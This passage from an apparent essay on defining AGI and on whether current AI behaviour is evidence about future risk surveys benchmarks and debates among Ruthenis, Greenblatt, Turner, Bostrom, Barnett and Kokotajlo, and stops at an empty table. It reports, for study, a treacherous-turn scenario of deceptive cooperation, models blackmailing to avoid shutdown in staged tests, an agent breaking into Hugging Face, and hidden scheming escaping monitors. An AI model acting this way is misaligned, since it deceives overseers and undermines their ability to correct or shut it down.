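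| 5. Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none |

"Levels of AGI" rated the leading chatbots of September 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics, so their overall grade was Emerging. A system's general grade is the level it reaches on *most* non-physical tasks, so a Competent AGI could still be very bad at some of them. The paper also warns that the order in which an AI acquires skills could matter for safety. For example, an AI may be dangerous if it learns a great deal of chemical engineering before it can reason well about ethics.

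The grid has only two values for breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five instead, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, includes their criticism of the two-way split.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a more exact approach. It defines AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its thinking. It scores models out of 100, with 10 points for each of ten broad abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the account of human intelligence that has shaped nearly all the major modern intelligence tests. A model earns points by passing specified tests. Common sense, for example, is worth 2 of the 10 points for general knowledge, which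 a model earns by scoring above 85% on a test of everyday physical reasoning and above 80% on one of moral judgement.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
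| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for storing memories, so neither could learn something in one conversation and keep it for the next. Users work around this by giving the model a very long text to read each time, such as all the code of a program. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make systems look more general than they are. They also warn that the total score can mislead, because an AI that scored 90 with nothing for long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores.

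Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every ability the same weight and to testing each system only once. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that adding up the scores lets excellence in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another. Adding the ten scores puts GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI, while multiplying them gives it zero, because one of them is zero. The test results don't establish which way of combining the scores is right.

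Definitions of AGI also differ on goal-directedness. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". Hendrycks and colleagues test planning but not autonomous action, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that they don't state whether a system that performs only when prompted would qualify. A very capable system that never acted without instructions might therefore be an AGI by their definition but not by OpenAI's.

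In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a newer scheme, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026). It also lists ten abilities, including attention, social understanding and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). Under the proposal, an AI system and a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school would take the same tests, and the system would be scored on each ability by the share of those people it beats. A system below the sample's median on even one ability has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. One above the median on all ten will probably do well at many. A system in the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample at each of them.

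The published profiles describe only hypothetical systems, and they treat a system's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks, separately from its capabilities. Good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social understanding are still scarce, and models may have seen the answers to many public tests during training.

Requiring a system to have all ten abilities is much stricter than requiring it to do most tasks. A model that interprets pictures worse than the average person could count as a Competent AGI under Morris and colleagues' framework and still have a significant weakness under Burnell and colleagues' framework.

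This variety gives companies latitude in what they announce. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports this alongside the model's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle worlds that tests how efficiently a system learns new skills. Astra scored 99.9% with special connecting software, using about half as many actions as people did, but 62.7% with the standard version. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, does not accept even a perfect score as proof of AGI, because the puzzle worlds are closed and follow fixed rules.

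Rather than test the model alone, Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools, since that is what people will use. They admit that a model then seems to become more intelligent when someone writes better software around it, even though the model itself has not changed.

### An exam of easy questions

Tests of hard problems show the best a model can do. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote *Humanity's First Exam* to measure how often the same models fail at things most people find easy. They took embarrassing AI mistakes shared on social media, sorted them by the skill involved and wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be simple to explain and easy for a person without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. At least one of five models from the first half of 2026 also had to get it wrong at least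 once in four tries.

The finished exam has 544 questions, some in text and some with pictures. In one, the test-taker sees a group of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, they must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

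Of the eighteen models tested, the five best answered 96% to 98% of the exam questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and across all the variants in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%. The lowest score among the twelve models that Kelly and colleagues chose as representative was 18.6%.

When one success in four tries was enough, the top five scored 100%. They could do these tasks, but not every time, so the exam separates reliability from breadth. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that psychologists make a similar distinction between competence and performance. A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's beliefs only because she didn't follow the question. A single success or failure doesn't prove whether an ability is present.

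Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols.

These figures exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the exam contains only questions of a kind that some model had already got wrong. Newer models are also catching up. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) reports significant progress over the previous six months.

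Even rare failures cause trouble when nobody can tell where they will occur. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes how a model can answer one question perfectly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. A user who knows only the model's average accuracy can't tell which kind of question they are asking.

### One ability or many

People who agree on all these scores can still disagree about what generality is. Some think it is a single ability that a system either has or lacks, and that having it leads to competence at almost everything. Others think it is a collection of many abilities that develop unevenly.

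The single-ability account draws on a comparison with chimpanzees. Their brains have the same basic layout as ours and are about a third of the size, yet only humans do algebra, write laws and fly to the Moon, skills that evolution never selected for. Yudkowsky and others conclude that a fairly small change gave humans an ability that works in every field. Ruthenis relies on a similar idea in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* when he argues that we can learn little about general systems from present ones.

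The comparison between chimpanzees and humans is striking, but it leaves out culture and the species in between. Humans inherit what earlier generations worked out, and a person who grew up without any teaching wouldn't get far with algebra either. Our ancestors made stone tools for more than two million years and improved them slowly. If we could test those ancestors today, we might find a gradual increase in ability rather than a gap.

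Test scores provide the other main support. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one common factor usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores, and looks for a similar factor in AI models. On four well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, one factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to build models that reason at length before answering. The newer models also seemed to differ in a second way, with some better at searching for solutions and others at recalling facts. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this.

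Even the 92% is weak evidence for a single ability. Later models tend to beat earlier ones at everything, so scores rise together whatever the cause. Models also learn from much the same text, and companies tune them to do well on known tests. Among humans, too, a common factor could come from many separate abilities that overlap. That factor also measures differences of degree between people, so it can't show that generality is something a system either has or lacks.

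The uneven-profile account fits the scores reported by Hendrycks and colleagues well. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, reasoning about new problems rose from 0 to 7 points, while storing memories stayed at 0 and speed at 3. A small experiment suggests one way such gaps can arise. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) trained a neural network on an artificial task in which the category of the next board of records depended partly on sums over the current one. The network learned to calculate the sums only patchily, which partly explained its failures at the task as a whole. A system can apparently get good at an advanced skill while its grasp of a simpler, underlying one remains patchy, though the evidence comes from a toy problem.

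The best systems of 2026 settle open problems in mathematics but sometimes miscount coffee mugs. Someone who holds the single-ability account could reply that these systems still lack the ability, but they would then have to accept that settling famous open problems doesn't require it, which makes it much narrower than most people had in mind. Or they could reply that the systems have the ability but see badly, as a great mathematician might. The exam gives this second reply some support, since most of the errors were visual and extra reasoning did little to fix them. Poor vision doesn't explain the other 27% of errors, though people make silly slips too. And if general systems already exist, nobody can explain the lack of a catastrophe so far by saying that AI isn't general yet.

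The uneven-profile account can explain an AI system that is good at mathematics but miscounts mugs, but it could explain almost any other combination of strengths and weaknesses too. It becomes testable only when it yields predictions, for instance that the remaining gaps will close at different times and that closing one won't suddenly raise all the other abilities. If giving models a lasting memory removed most of their other weaknesses within months, that would be evidence for a single underlying ability.

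The evidence so far best fits a mixture of general and skill-specific causes. Larger training runs and better methods improve nearly all skills at once, which accounts for the common factor, while some skills lag for separate reasons. Abrupt changes are still possible. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, and replacing the worst part can greatly improve the whole engine.

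### If there is no sharp line

On the uneven-profile account, or on a mixture, "not yet general" describes how far a system still has to go, like "not yet fluent" in a language, and people can reasonably disagree about when it gets there. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AGI has no clear threshold because the various capabilities won't all develop at the same time. It recommends watching for specific ones instead: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and AI research without human help. It notes that an AI could fail to count as AGI because it can't fold clothes and still threaten national security.

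Evidence from present systems then bears on later ones by degree, and the odds form of Bayes' rule can account for this. In the earlier example, a clean examination for hidden aims lowered a 10% estimate to about 7%. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the dangerous system, if one is coming, will resemble the examined model in the way that matters. If it doesn't, a clean result is 90% likely, just as in a safe world. The chance of a clean result in a world headed for catastrophe then rises from 60% to 75%, halfway to 90%, and the estimate falls only to 8.5%. With a 10% chance of resemblance, it falls only to 9.7%. Finding hidden aims also changes the estimate less, raising it to 22% instead of 31% when the chance of resemblance is 50%.

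How closely we should assume partial systems resemble general ones depends on which property would make the general ones dangerous. If the worry is that AI will pursue its own aims against resistance, the good behaviour of a 2023 chatbot deserves little weight, however broad its knowledge, because it hardly pursued anything. The behaviour of a 2026 agent deserves a good deal more, including the July test in which one broke into Hugging Face.

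## The argument that systems short of general intelligence tell us almost nothing

Finding nothing dangerous in an AI model lowers a risk estimate only a little if that model is unlikely to resemble the dangerous system to come. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (December 2023), the AI alignment writer Thane Ruthenis argued that existing models have almost no resemblance to such a system. He was answering people who had studied language models, found no sign of hidden scheming and concluded that the older fears about AI were mistaken. He agreed with their findings but thought they had no bearing on the kind of AI that people had feared.

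### The argument step by step

1. The fear that AI will kill everyone concerns one kind of system. It understands the world as well as people do, works out which actions would achieve its aims, and can secretly plan against anyone in its way.
2. Language models don't do this.
3. Their harmlessness therefore shows that they are not systems of this kind. It doesn't show that systems of this kind are harmless.
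4. Language models are safe because they can't plan in this way, and for the same reason they can't match people's general ability. Ruthenis calls the ceiling on their danger and the ceiling on their ability "the same limit".
5. AI companies want to match people's general ability, so they are trying to remove that limit.
6. When they succeed, the old fears will apply in full to the new system, and what researchers learned from earlier models will be of little help.

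The first step of the argument uses evidence from human beings, the only general intelligences anyone had observed. Cleverer people tend to be better at getting what they want and at deceiving others. People whose values differ only slightly have often fought bitterly, as they have over heresies. Ruthenis infers that an AI cleverer than us could outwit us, and that a small difference in values would be enough to make it try. He thinks an AI with the abilities of a human genius could probably do this without rapidly improving itself.

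The third step follows if the first two are true. A chemist who finds that water doesn't burn has learned that water isn't petrol, but nothing about whether petrol burns. On this argument, language models are equally likely to behave well whether or not general AI will turn out deadly, so the likelihood ratio in the odds form of Bayes' rule is 1. Their good behaviour could still lower an estimate of the risk by a given date, since it suggests that present methods won't lead to general AI. Ruthenis thought in 2023 that companies could make language models a thousand times larger, with the same kind of training, and never create a risk of extinction, and that the danger would come from whatever they built next.

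The argument depends mostly on the claim that safety and limited ability have the same cause. If that claim is false, companies might get the abilities they want without the danger. The claim could also become true by definition if "general" simply means "able to plot". An AI that doesn't plot would then not be general however much it achieved, and no observation could count against the claim. Ruthenis avoided this by predicting that language models would never do anything really interesting, such as make great scientific discoveries by inventing whole new fields on their own.

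### A small change that nobody checks

Ruthenis described how the switch from safe to dangerous systems might happen. A researcher studies how present models work and correctly concludes that their training can't produce a hidden planner. She remembers the conclusion, "AI is safe", and forgets the details it depended on. Years later, she finds a small change that fixes a weakness in the design. The change also removes one of the properties that had made the models safe, but she still thinks of the system as a language model with a minor adjustment. She tests it, sees that it works well and trains a much larger version.

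In the larger version, an AGI has aims of its own and knows to hide them. Nobody is looking for them, because everyone involved believes that such systems can't exist. The AGI gains power almost unopposed, and then everyone dies.

Under the statistical methods of safety engineering, an old version's record can support a new version only if the change probably didn't make the system less safe. Ruthenis gives a reason to expect that changes to AI systems will make them less safe. Researchers are looking for changes that remove the limits on what models can do. If the same limits keep the models safe, researchers will tend to find changes that make the earlier assurances worthless.

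The story is less plausible in one respect than it was in 2023. Developers now test for scheming and monitor models' written reasoning, so it is unlikely that nobody would look for it. They could still miss it, since a test built around one design may not catch what another design does. The story also depends on a sharp break, which Ruthenis expects because he thinks a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. If abilities develop unevenly instead, some intermediate models should scheme clumsily and get caught.

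### What his critics said

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepted much of the argument. He agreed that the ordinary good behaviour of chatbots is weak evidence about more powerful systems, though he said this wasn't a very original point. But he rejected the claim that current systems provide "nearly no data", because researchers can also run experiments on them. For instance, they can deliberately train a model to have a bad trait and then check whether their methods find or remove it. Such an experiment can provide significant evidence even if the model would never have schemed on its own.

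Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate and that he had perhaps wanted something eye-catching. He also agreed that present models reveal something about how training shapes a system. He kept to the narrower claim that today's models may lack some of the computations an AGI would perform, so nobody should assume that an AGI will share their limitations.

Greenblatt also questioned whether an AI must be able to plot in secret to be useful. A language model produces text piece by piece, with one pass through its network for each piece. An agent could do its serious planning in the text, where people can read it, while a single pass remained too weak for any planning worth worrying about. Such an agent might automate research without being able to hide a plot, a possibility Greenblatt put at around 15%. Ruthenis replied that a system able to automate all research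 but unable to plan makes no sense. Greenblatt basically agreed, but said that the agent he imagined does plan, in text that people can read.

This separates the ability to plan from the ability to hide the planning, a distinction missing from the argument. Safety would then depend on whether the written reasoning accurately records what drives the model. Another participant thought that developers would be in a good position if they could guarantee this, but that they were not on course to do so.

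Alex Turner, who helped develop a theory of how networks learn values from training, objected to using humans as evidence about AI. He said one could draw a different lesson from them, since humans tend not to destroy the world and tend to care about other humans. An analogy is trustworthy when the same mechanism produces the result in both cases. An electronic circuit, for example, can simulate a spring because nearly the same equations describe both. Turner asked what mechanism people and future AI are supposed to share, and in particular why an AI would have aims that carry over between situations, so that it pursued them reliably over time.

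Ruthenis answered that nobody knows how general intelligence works in people, so nobody can say whether it comes with a capacity for deceit, though in people, the only known case, it does. He therefore thought developers should have to prove that a larger or altered model won't be a deadly AGI before they build it. Turner thought this bar far too high, although he put the chance of a huge catastrophe at 5–15%. He expected dangerous agents to come from the software that people build around models, and he expected companies and society to deal with problems as they appeared.

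The burden of proof matters a good deal for policy, but it can't settle how likely general ability is to bring deceit with it. If nobody knows, the reasonable probability is somewhere between 0 and 1, and evidence can change it. Another commenter suggested that language models that are useful yet easy to steer are 1.5 to 2 times as likely if AI can greatly speed up science without dangerous planning as they are if it can't. Someone who starts at 50% on that hypothesis should then move to between 60% and 67%.

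He imagined that people fear an invasion by intelligent aliens, and that scientists catch an animal from the aliens' planet. The animal is as clever as a chimpanzee and happily follows instructions and summarises novels. He thought this would surely be some comfort. Ruthenis countered with the example of a tribe that adopts a stray puppy from a technologically advanced city nearby. The puppy grows up loyal, but the city's rulers may still be planning to wipe out the tribe for its land.

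The puppy analogy is a fair reply if all we have seen is friendliness. But the commenter also argued that models could already do impressive intellectual work and seemed to have no hidden drives of their own. He asked Ruthenis when he would start to update, if he hadn't already. That is a good question for anyone who thinks we learn nothing from partial systems, because we ought to learn something from an AI that is almost general.

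A later reviewer of the essay agreed that facts about today's AI don't automatically carry over to whatever people call AI in the future, but thought Ruthenis had overstated his case. The reviewer saw no proof that language models can't become general or that they are bound to be safe. A model that learns to predict what people write has to predict their decisions, and might become an agent by doing so. The success of fairly simple methods at so many tasks also suggests that the models have captured some of what makes brains intelligent.

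The reviewer nevertheless thought that success at aligning existing models does little to reduce the fear, because the theories that predicted catastrophe also predicted roughly the present level of alignment. Those theories predict trouble when people give an AI a complicated goal that is hard to specify, the AI has to act in situations that nobody can simulate well in training and where a mistake could be catastrophic, and the task demands enough ability for the AI to make such a mistake. No system at the time met all three conditions.

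If the theories predicted this beforehand, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, as Ruthenis claims. But the review doesn't cite any such predictions, and a theory can easily seem to fit after the event. The conditions also offer less reassurance each year. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was in a situation its testers hadn't foreseen, though it had no means of causing a catastrophe.

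### The mathematics of 2026

Ruthenis's prediction about discoveries has now faced a severe test. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Willison (2025), asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not." The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open question in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with an internal version of the company's model Claude.

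The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified it as correct the next day. Others soon compressed it to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, as Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes.

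Ruthenis had written about discoveries that models make on their own, but this one was joint work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov had used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credited Claude with the crucial steps, wrote that near the end it had "far outpaced" him, and admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts it contributed.

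Other results from the year are better evidence of what models can do alone. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Alberto (2026) reports in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that this was the first time an AI had solved a prominent open problem central to its subfield without human help.

In the summer, OpenAI used an early version of its next model on ten problems whose main question had gone at least a decade without progress. It spent less than $2,000 on each solution, though Willison (2026) points out that it didn't disclose how many problems it had tried without success. On 6 October it released 722 papers with more than 372 complete or partial proofs, of which computers had verified about 300. Each had taken about three hours of computing time, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*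 (2026). Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, found that every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public had been solved overnight.

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each in 2000. Mathematicians had previously solved only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, according to Hindustan Times.

Language models, or systems built on them, have done things that are interesting by almost any standard, some of them without help. They haven't clearly invented a new field. People had posed the problems they solved, and Defector notes that mathematicians usually find new conjectures while struggling with old ones. Results in physics are also mixed. An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens, the units of text that models process, in an unsuccessful attempt at a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

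### How Ruthenis's view changed

Ruthenis had commented on this possibility before it happened. *A Bear Case*, which he published in March 2025, predicted that no known method would lead to AGI. He expected further training to make models reliable only where answers are easy to check, reports of discoveries by AI to turn out misleading or cherry-picked, and GPT-6 to bring nothing fundamentally new. He doubted that AI would "solve" mathematics, but added that if it did, this might invalidate his other predictions.

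The contrast between mathematics and physics somewhat supports his point about checking, since a computer can check a proof but not a theory of gravity. His forecasts about discoveries and GPT-6 look wrong.

*4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, a later essay that appears to be his, takes a different position on mathematics, arguing that language models could automate formal mathematics without being AGI. People can hold only a few ideas in mind at once and learn only so much in a lifetime, so they often need a new concept to solve a hard problem. A model can consider far more ideas at once and recall an obscure theorem that happens to fit. On this account, inventing probability theory is a different kind of achievement from proving a statement someone else has written down.

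The essay dates from 2025, before the major results, so this point was not an excuse made up afterwards. But it makes the view harder to test, because the view is now compatible with a proof of almost any existing conjecture.

The author describes present models as sleepwalkers, which respond to a blend of similar problems from their training instead of the one in front of them. He sets out four scenarios and gives each a rough probability. He thinks AI could automate formal mathematics in all four, so the results of 2026 don't rule any of them out. They would still shift the probabilities if they were more likely in some scenarios than in others. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such results by the end of 2026 was 10% in the most sceptical scenario and 40% in each of the others.

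| Scenario | What it means | Probability in 2025 | Probability after the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already awake | Present models are generally intelligent | 5% | 12.5% |
| Impending awakening | Further progress will suddenly make them so | 10% | 25% |
| Sleepwalking singularity | They never become general, but can automate their own improvement | 5% | 12.5% |
| Dead to the world | Neither happens | 80% | 50% |

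The 80% also includes versions of the third scenario in which the final system is a disappointment. If the 40% chance were 20% instead, the 80% would fall to 67%. The direction would be the same as long as the results were more likely in the other three scenarios.

Ruthenis also seems to have changed his mind about safety. In 2023 he wrote that language models of any size would pose no threat of extinction. In the third scenario of the later essay, a system that never becomes general could still kill everyone, because billions of fast copies with ordinary planning skills might be enough. He thinks this is unlikely but no longer rules it out, so a system that lacks general ability isn't necessarily safe. His main fear is still a new type of AI, which the researcher Steven Byrnes also expects. *A Bear Case* predicts that it will probably arrive in the 2030s and that, by default, everyone would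 die within a year of its arrival.

### Two ways to revise the argument

Someone who found the 2023 argument convincing and accepts that AI has since made great discoveries has to revise their view. They could drop the claim that safety and limited ability have the same cause. In that case, models can do brilliant intellectual work without the kind of planning that makes people dangerous to each other. Companies might then get much of what they want from AI without building anything that plots, and the good behaviour of capable models would be better evidence of how later ones will behave.

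But mathematics may be an unusually favourable case. No one is working against the model, and a computer can check its proofs. An AI trying to run a company or win an election would have to predict what other people will do and adjust when they resist, which may require the dangerous kind of planning. Giving up the claim also removes Ruthenis's only reason for thinking that very large language models could not become dangerous.

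The alternative is to keep the claim and conclude that the systems of 2026 no longer belong to the class that Ruthenis called safe. He limited his assurance to the training methods of the time. Since then, companies have trained models to reason at length and built them into agents that pursue a goal over many steps. On this view, the change he warned about would already have happened, though in several well-publicised stages rather than through one overlooked adjustment, and by his own argument the old fears would now apply in full.

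If present systems already counted as general AI, anyone who had given it only an even chance of arriving by some date would have to double their estimate of the risk of catastrophe by then. But the behaviour of present systems would also be direct evidence about general AI, and good behaviour would bring the estimate part of the way back down.

The claim of "nearly no data" is therefore hard to defend for the systems of 2026 on either revision. It can be defended only by accepting the later essay's position that even the greatest proofs don't require general intelligence. Researchers can't use the proofs to choose between the two revisions, because a model that plots and a model that doesn't could write the same proof. They have to look at how the models behave.

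## The argument that good behaviour in present systems lowers the risk

Most AI models behave well most of the time. In 2014, when there was little such behaviour to judge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how people might draw the wrong lesson from it. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints the story from his book *Superintelligence*. AI systems gradually come to run trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. Some make terrible mistakes, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic or a drone firing at civilians. Investigators blame the systems' poor judgement, so engineers build smarter ones, which have fewer accidents. People conclude from solid statistics that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is".

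Then some researchers come close to building a general intelligence. They test it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no damage, and it behaves better and better as they make it smarter. By now it is hard to argue against releasing it, because the alarmists have been wrong for decades, whole industries depend on the technology, and the latest test results are excellent. The story ends in catastrophe after the researchers let the AI out.

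Bostrom calls this a *treacherous turn*. While the AI is weak, it cooperates, and more so as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and starts to remake the world according to its own values. The statistics in the story were accurate, but they came from systems that could not have gained anything by turning on people.

The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions predicted in 2014, the year the book came out, that critics would attack the reasoning in this chapter as a weak point. The reasoning invites this criticism because, if a dangerous AI and a safe one both do well in every test, good test results cannot refute the warning.

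### Two ways it could happen

The better-known way is deliberate pretence. The AI already has aims that its makers would reject, and it realises that they would stop it if they knew, so it behaves well until they can no longer stop it. Bostrom adds that such an AI might not even try to survive. If it expects its makers to replace it with a machine that has similar aims, it might malfunction in a way that falsely reassures the engineers, so that they trust the next machine more.

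The other way begins without pretence. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time it can do this only by being useful, so it gives good answers, has a delightful personality and earns money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. If it can already overpower everyone, it goes ahead. If it can't, it may start hiding the idea.

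Finding no hidden plot is good evidence against the first version but very little evidence against the second. A pretender is hiding its real goals, and researchers might find traces of them in the model's written reasoning or catch a clumsy early attempt to act on them. If researchers could read the thoughts of the sponsor's assistant perfectly, they would still find a system that wants to please and has nothing to hide yet, because the flaw is in a goal that matches what people want only as long as the AI's options are limited.

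### Barnett's case for updating

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who has since co-founded the AI company Mechanize, complained about a reply he kept getting when he argued that people should be more hopeful because language models follow human wishes. The reply was that nobody had ever doubted an AI could *understand* human wishes, and that the hard part was getting it to care. Barnett thought this missed his point, because he was talking about what the models do.

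His argument runs as follows.

1. Around 2015, writers on AI risk thought it would be hard to build a general AI that carries out people's intentions without harmful side effects and lets them switch it off.
2. Models like GPT-4 are general enough to put this to the test. They know what an off-switch is and can explain what would happen if someone used it.
3. They still let people shut them down, pursue no long-term goals unless developers train them to, and generally do what users mean.
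4. They aren't doing this as part of a plan to gain power later.
5. So alignment should look easier than it did in 2015.

Barnett's second step is to respond to Bostrom's story, in which the reassuring safety record comes from narrow systems such as cars. He wrote that he would not have made his argument about self-driving cars in 2019, although they were already fairly safe.

He claimed that people should update significantly because some of the traditional problems were on their way to being solved, but he did not claim that alignment was solved. He said he couldn't rule out that it becomes very difficult above some level of intelligence.

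How large the update should be depends on what a person expected. Suppose alignment is either easy, or hard in a way that shows up in weak systems, or hard in a way that shows up only in strongly goal-directed ones. Suppose also that the good behaviour seen so far had a 90% chance if alignment is easy, 30% if trouble comes early and 90% if it comes late. Two people who both start with a 70% chance that alignment is hard can then end up far apart:

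| | Expected early trouble: before | after | Expected late trouble: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 30% | 50% | 30% | 32% |
| Hard, trouble comes early | 60% | 33% | 10% | 4% |
| Hard, trouble comes late | 10% | 17% | 60% | 64% |

The first person's estimate falls from 70% to 50%, and the second's falls from 70% to only 68%. In both cases late trouble becomes more likely, though the total risk falls. This is why Barnett and his opponents spent so much time on what people had written a decade earlier. He thought the old literature implied early trouble, and they thought it implied late trouble.

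### Kokotajlo's replies

Barnett's main opponent was Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher. He said the pessimists had always expected an AI to follow instructions while it was too weak to seize power, and quoted Bostrom's story as evidence. Barnett objected that the story is about a machine that pretends, and hardly anyone thinks GPT-4 was pretending.

Kokotajlo agreed that it probably wasn't. But he thought Bostrom's second version plausibly fitted GPT-4. Its values might be close to what people want without being quite right, so a far more intelligent system with the same values would eventually notice the gap and start to work against people. He wasn't confident of this and accepted that the values might be good enough. He also expected later systems to come from fresh training runs, which would probably change their values anyway.

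Next he questioned whether the models had faced the relevant test. He said GPT-4 and its contemporaries were general but "only a tiny bit agentic", or hardly goal-directed in the terms used here. Nobody had trained them to pursue long-term goals, and they were very bad at it when people tried to get them to. In his view they weren't the kind of system that he, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had warned about.

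Kokotajlo did think language models were good news, because they gained knowledge of the world before they learned to act. People used to expect the reverse, with AI perhaps first mastering a series of harder and harder video games. An AI that developed that way might already have been plotting by the time it began to seem friendly. The actual order gives researchers time to study models from the inside, to use weaker models to police stronger ones, and to read what a model writes as it reasons. Kokotajlo said he had already taken this into account, and that it explained less than half of his growing optimism about the technical problem. Over the same years he had become more pessimistic about how much time was left, cooperation between companies and investment in safety. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 50%.

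Barnett almost entirely agreed with those reasons for hope, but he thought the rest of the argument relied on a trick of definition. If people build useful AI that accepts correction, he argued, someone can always say it isn't the kind they were worried about. And if correctable AI works as well as any other, nobody needs to build the worrying kind. Kokotajlo replied that the industry's next step was to make AI much more goal-directed, and that he doubted present methods, which he summed up as prompting and imperfect training, would keep such systems correctable.

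So they tried to find a prediction. Barnett said that over the next few years models would become significantly more goal-directed but stay about as willing to accept correction. He thought this would hold for systems trained with 10 to 1,000 times more computing power. He added that if GPT-5 or GPT-6 passed a proper test of how well a model understands its own situation, it would probably still be easy to shut down or delete, with no resistance by default.

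Kokotajlo suspected that his own view would not predict anything different from this until it was too late. He feared that problems with correcting AI would stay mild while it was worse than people at acting over long periods, and become severe around the time it caught up. When Barnett asked how sharp that change would be, Kokotajlo said he didn't know. He granted that if catching up took years, people would have a long time to learn from half-capable agents.

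The first half of Barnett's prediction has come true, since models now do tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The second half is harder to judge, because some models have used blackmail to avoid shutdown in staged tests, but several later ones almost never do.

The exchange alone could not have brought the two men to agreement. Barnett put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 20% if there is no global pause. To move someone from 50% to 20%, an observation has to be four times as likely if catastrophe is avoided as if it happens. Few people would claim that a chatbot's good behaviour is such strong evidence.

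### Six incidents

The dispute became much less friendly in November 2025, when *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) attacked *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The three critics founded Mechanize, which Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* calls an "RL environment startup". Mechanize builds simulated tasks in which AI models practise and receive rewards. Its long-term aim is to automate all valuable work.

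Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that present training methods will give AI strange, unintended preferences, and that a sufficiently powerful AI with such preferences will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Their evidence from existing models is in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of the book's online supplement. They accept that models are helpful to most users most of the time. But a system that deeply wants to help would behave that way, and so would one with odd drives that usually lead it to be helpful, so they list six cases from unusual situations.

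| Case | Where it happened |
|---|---|
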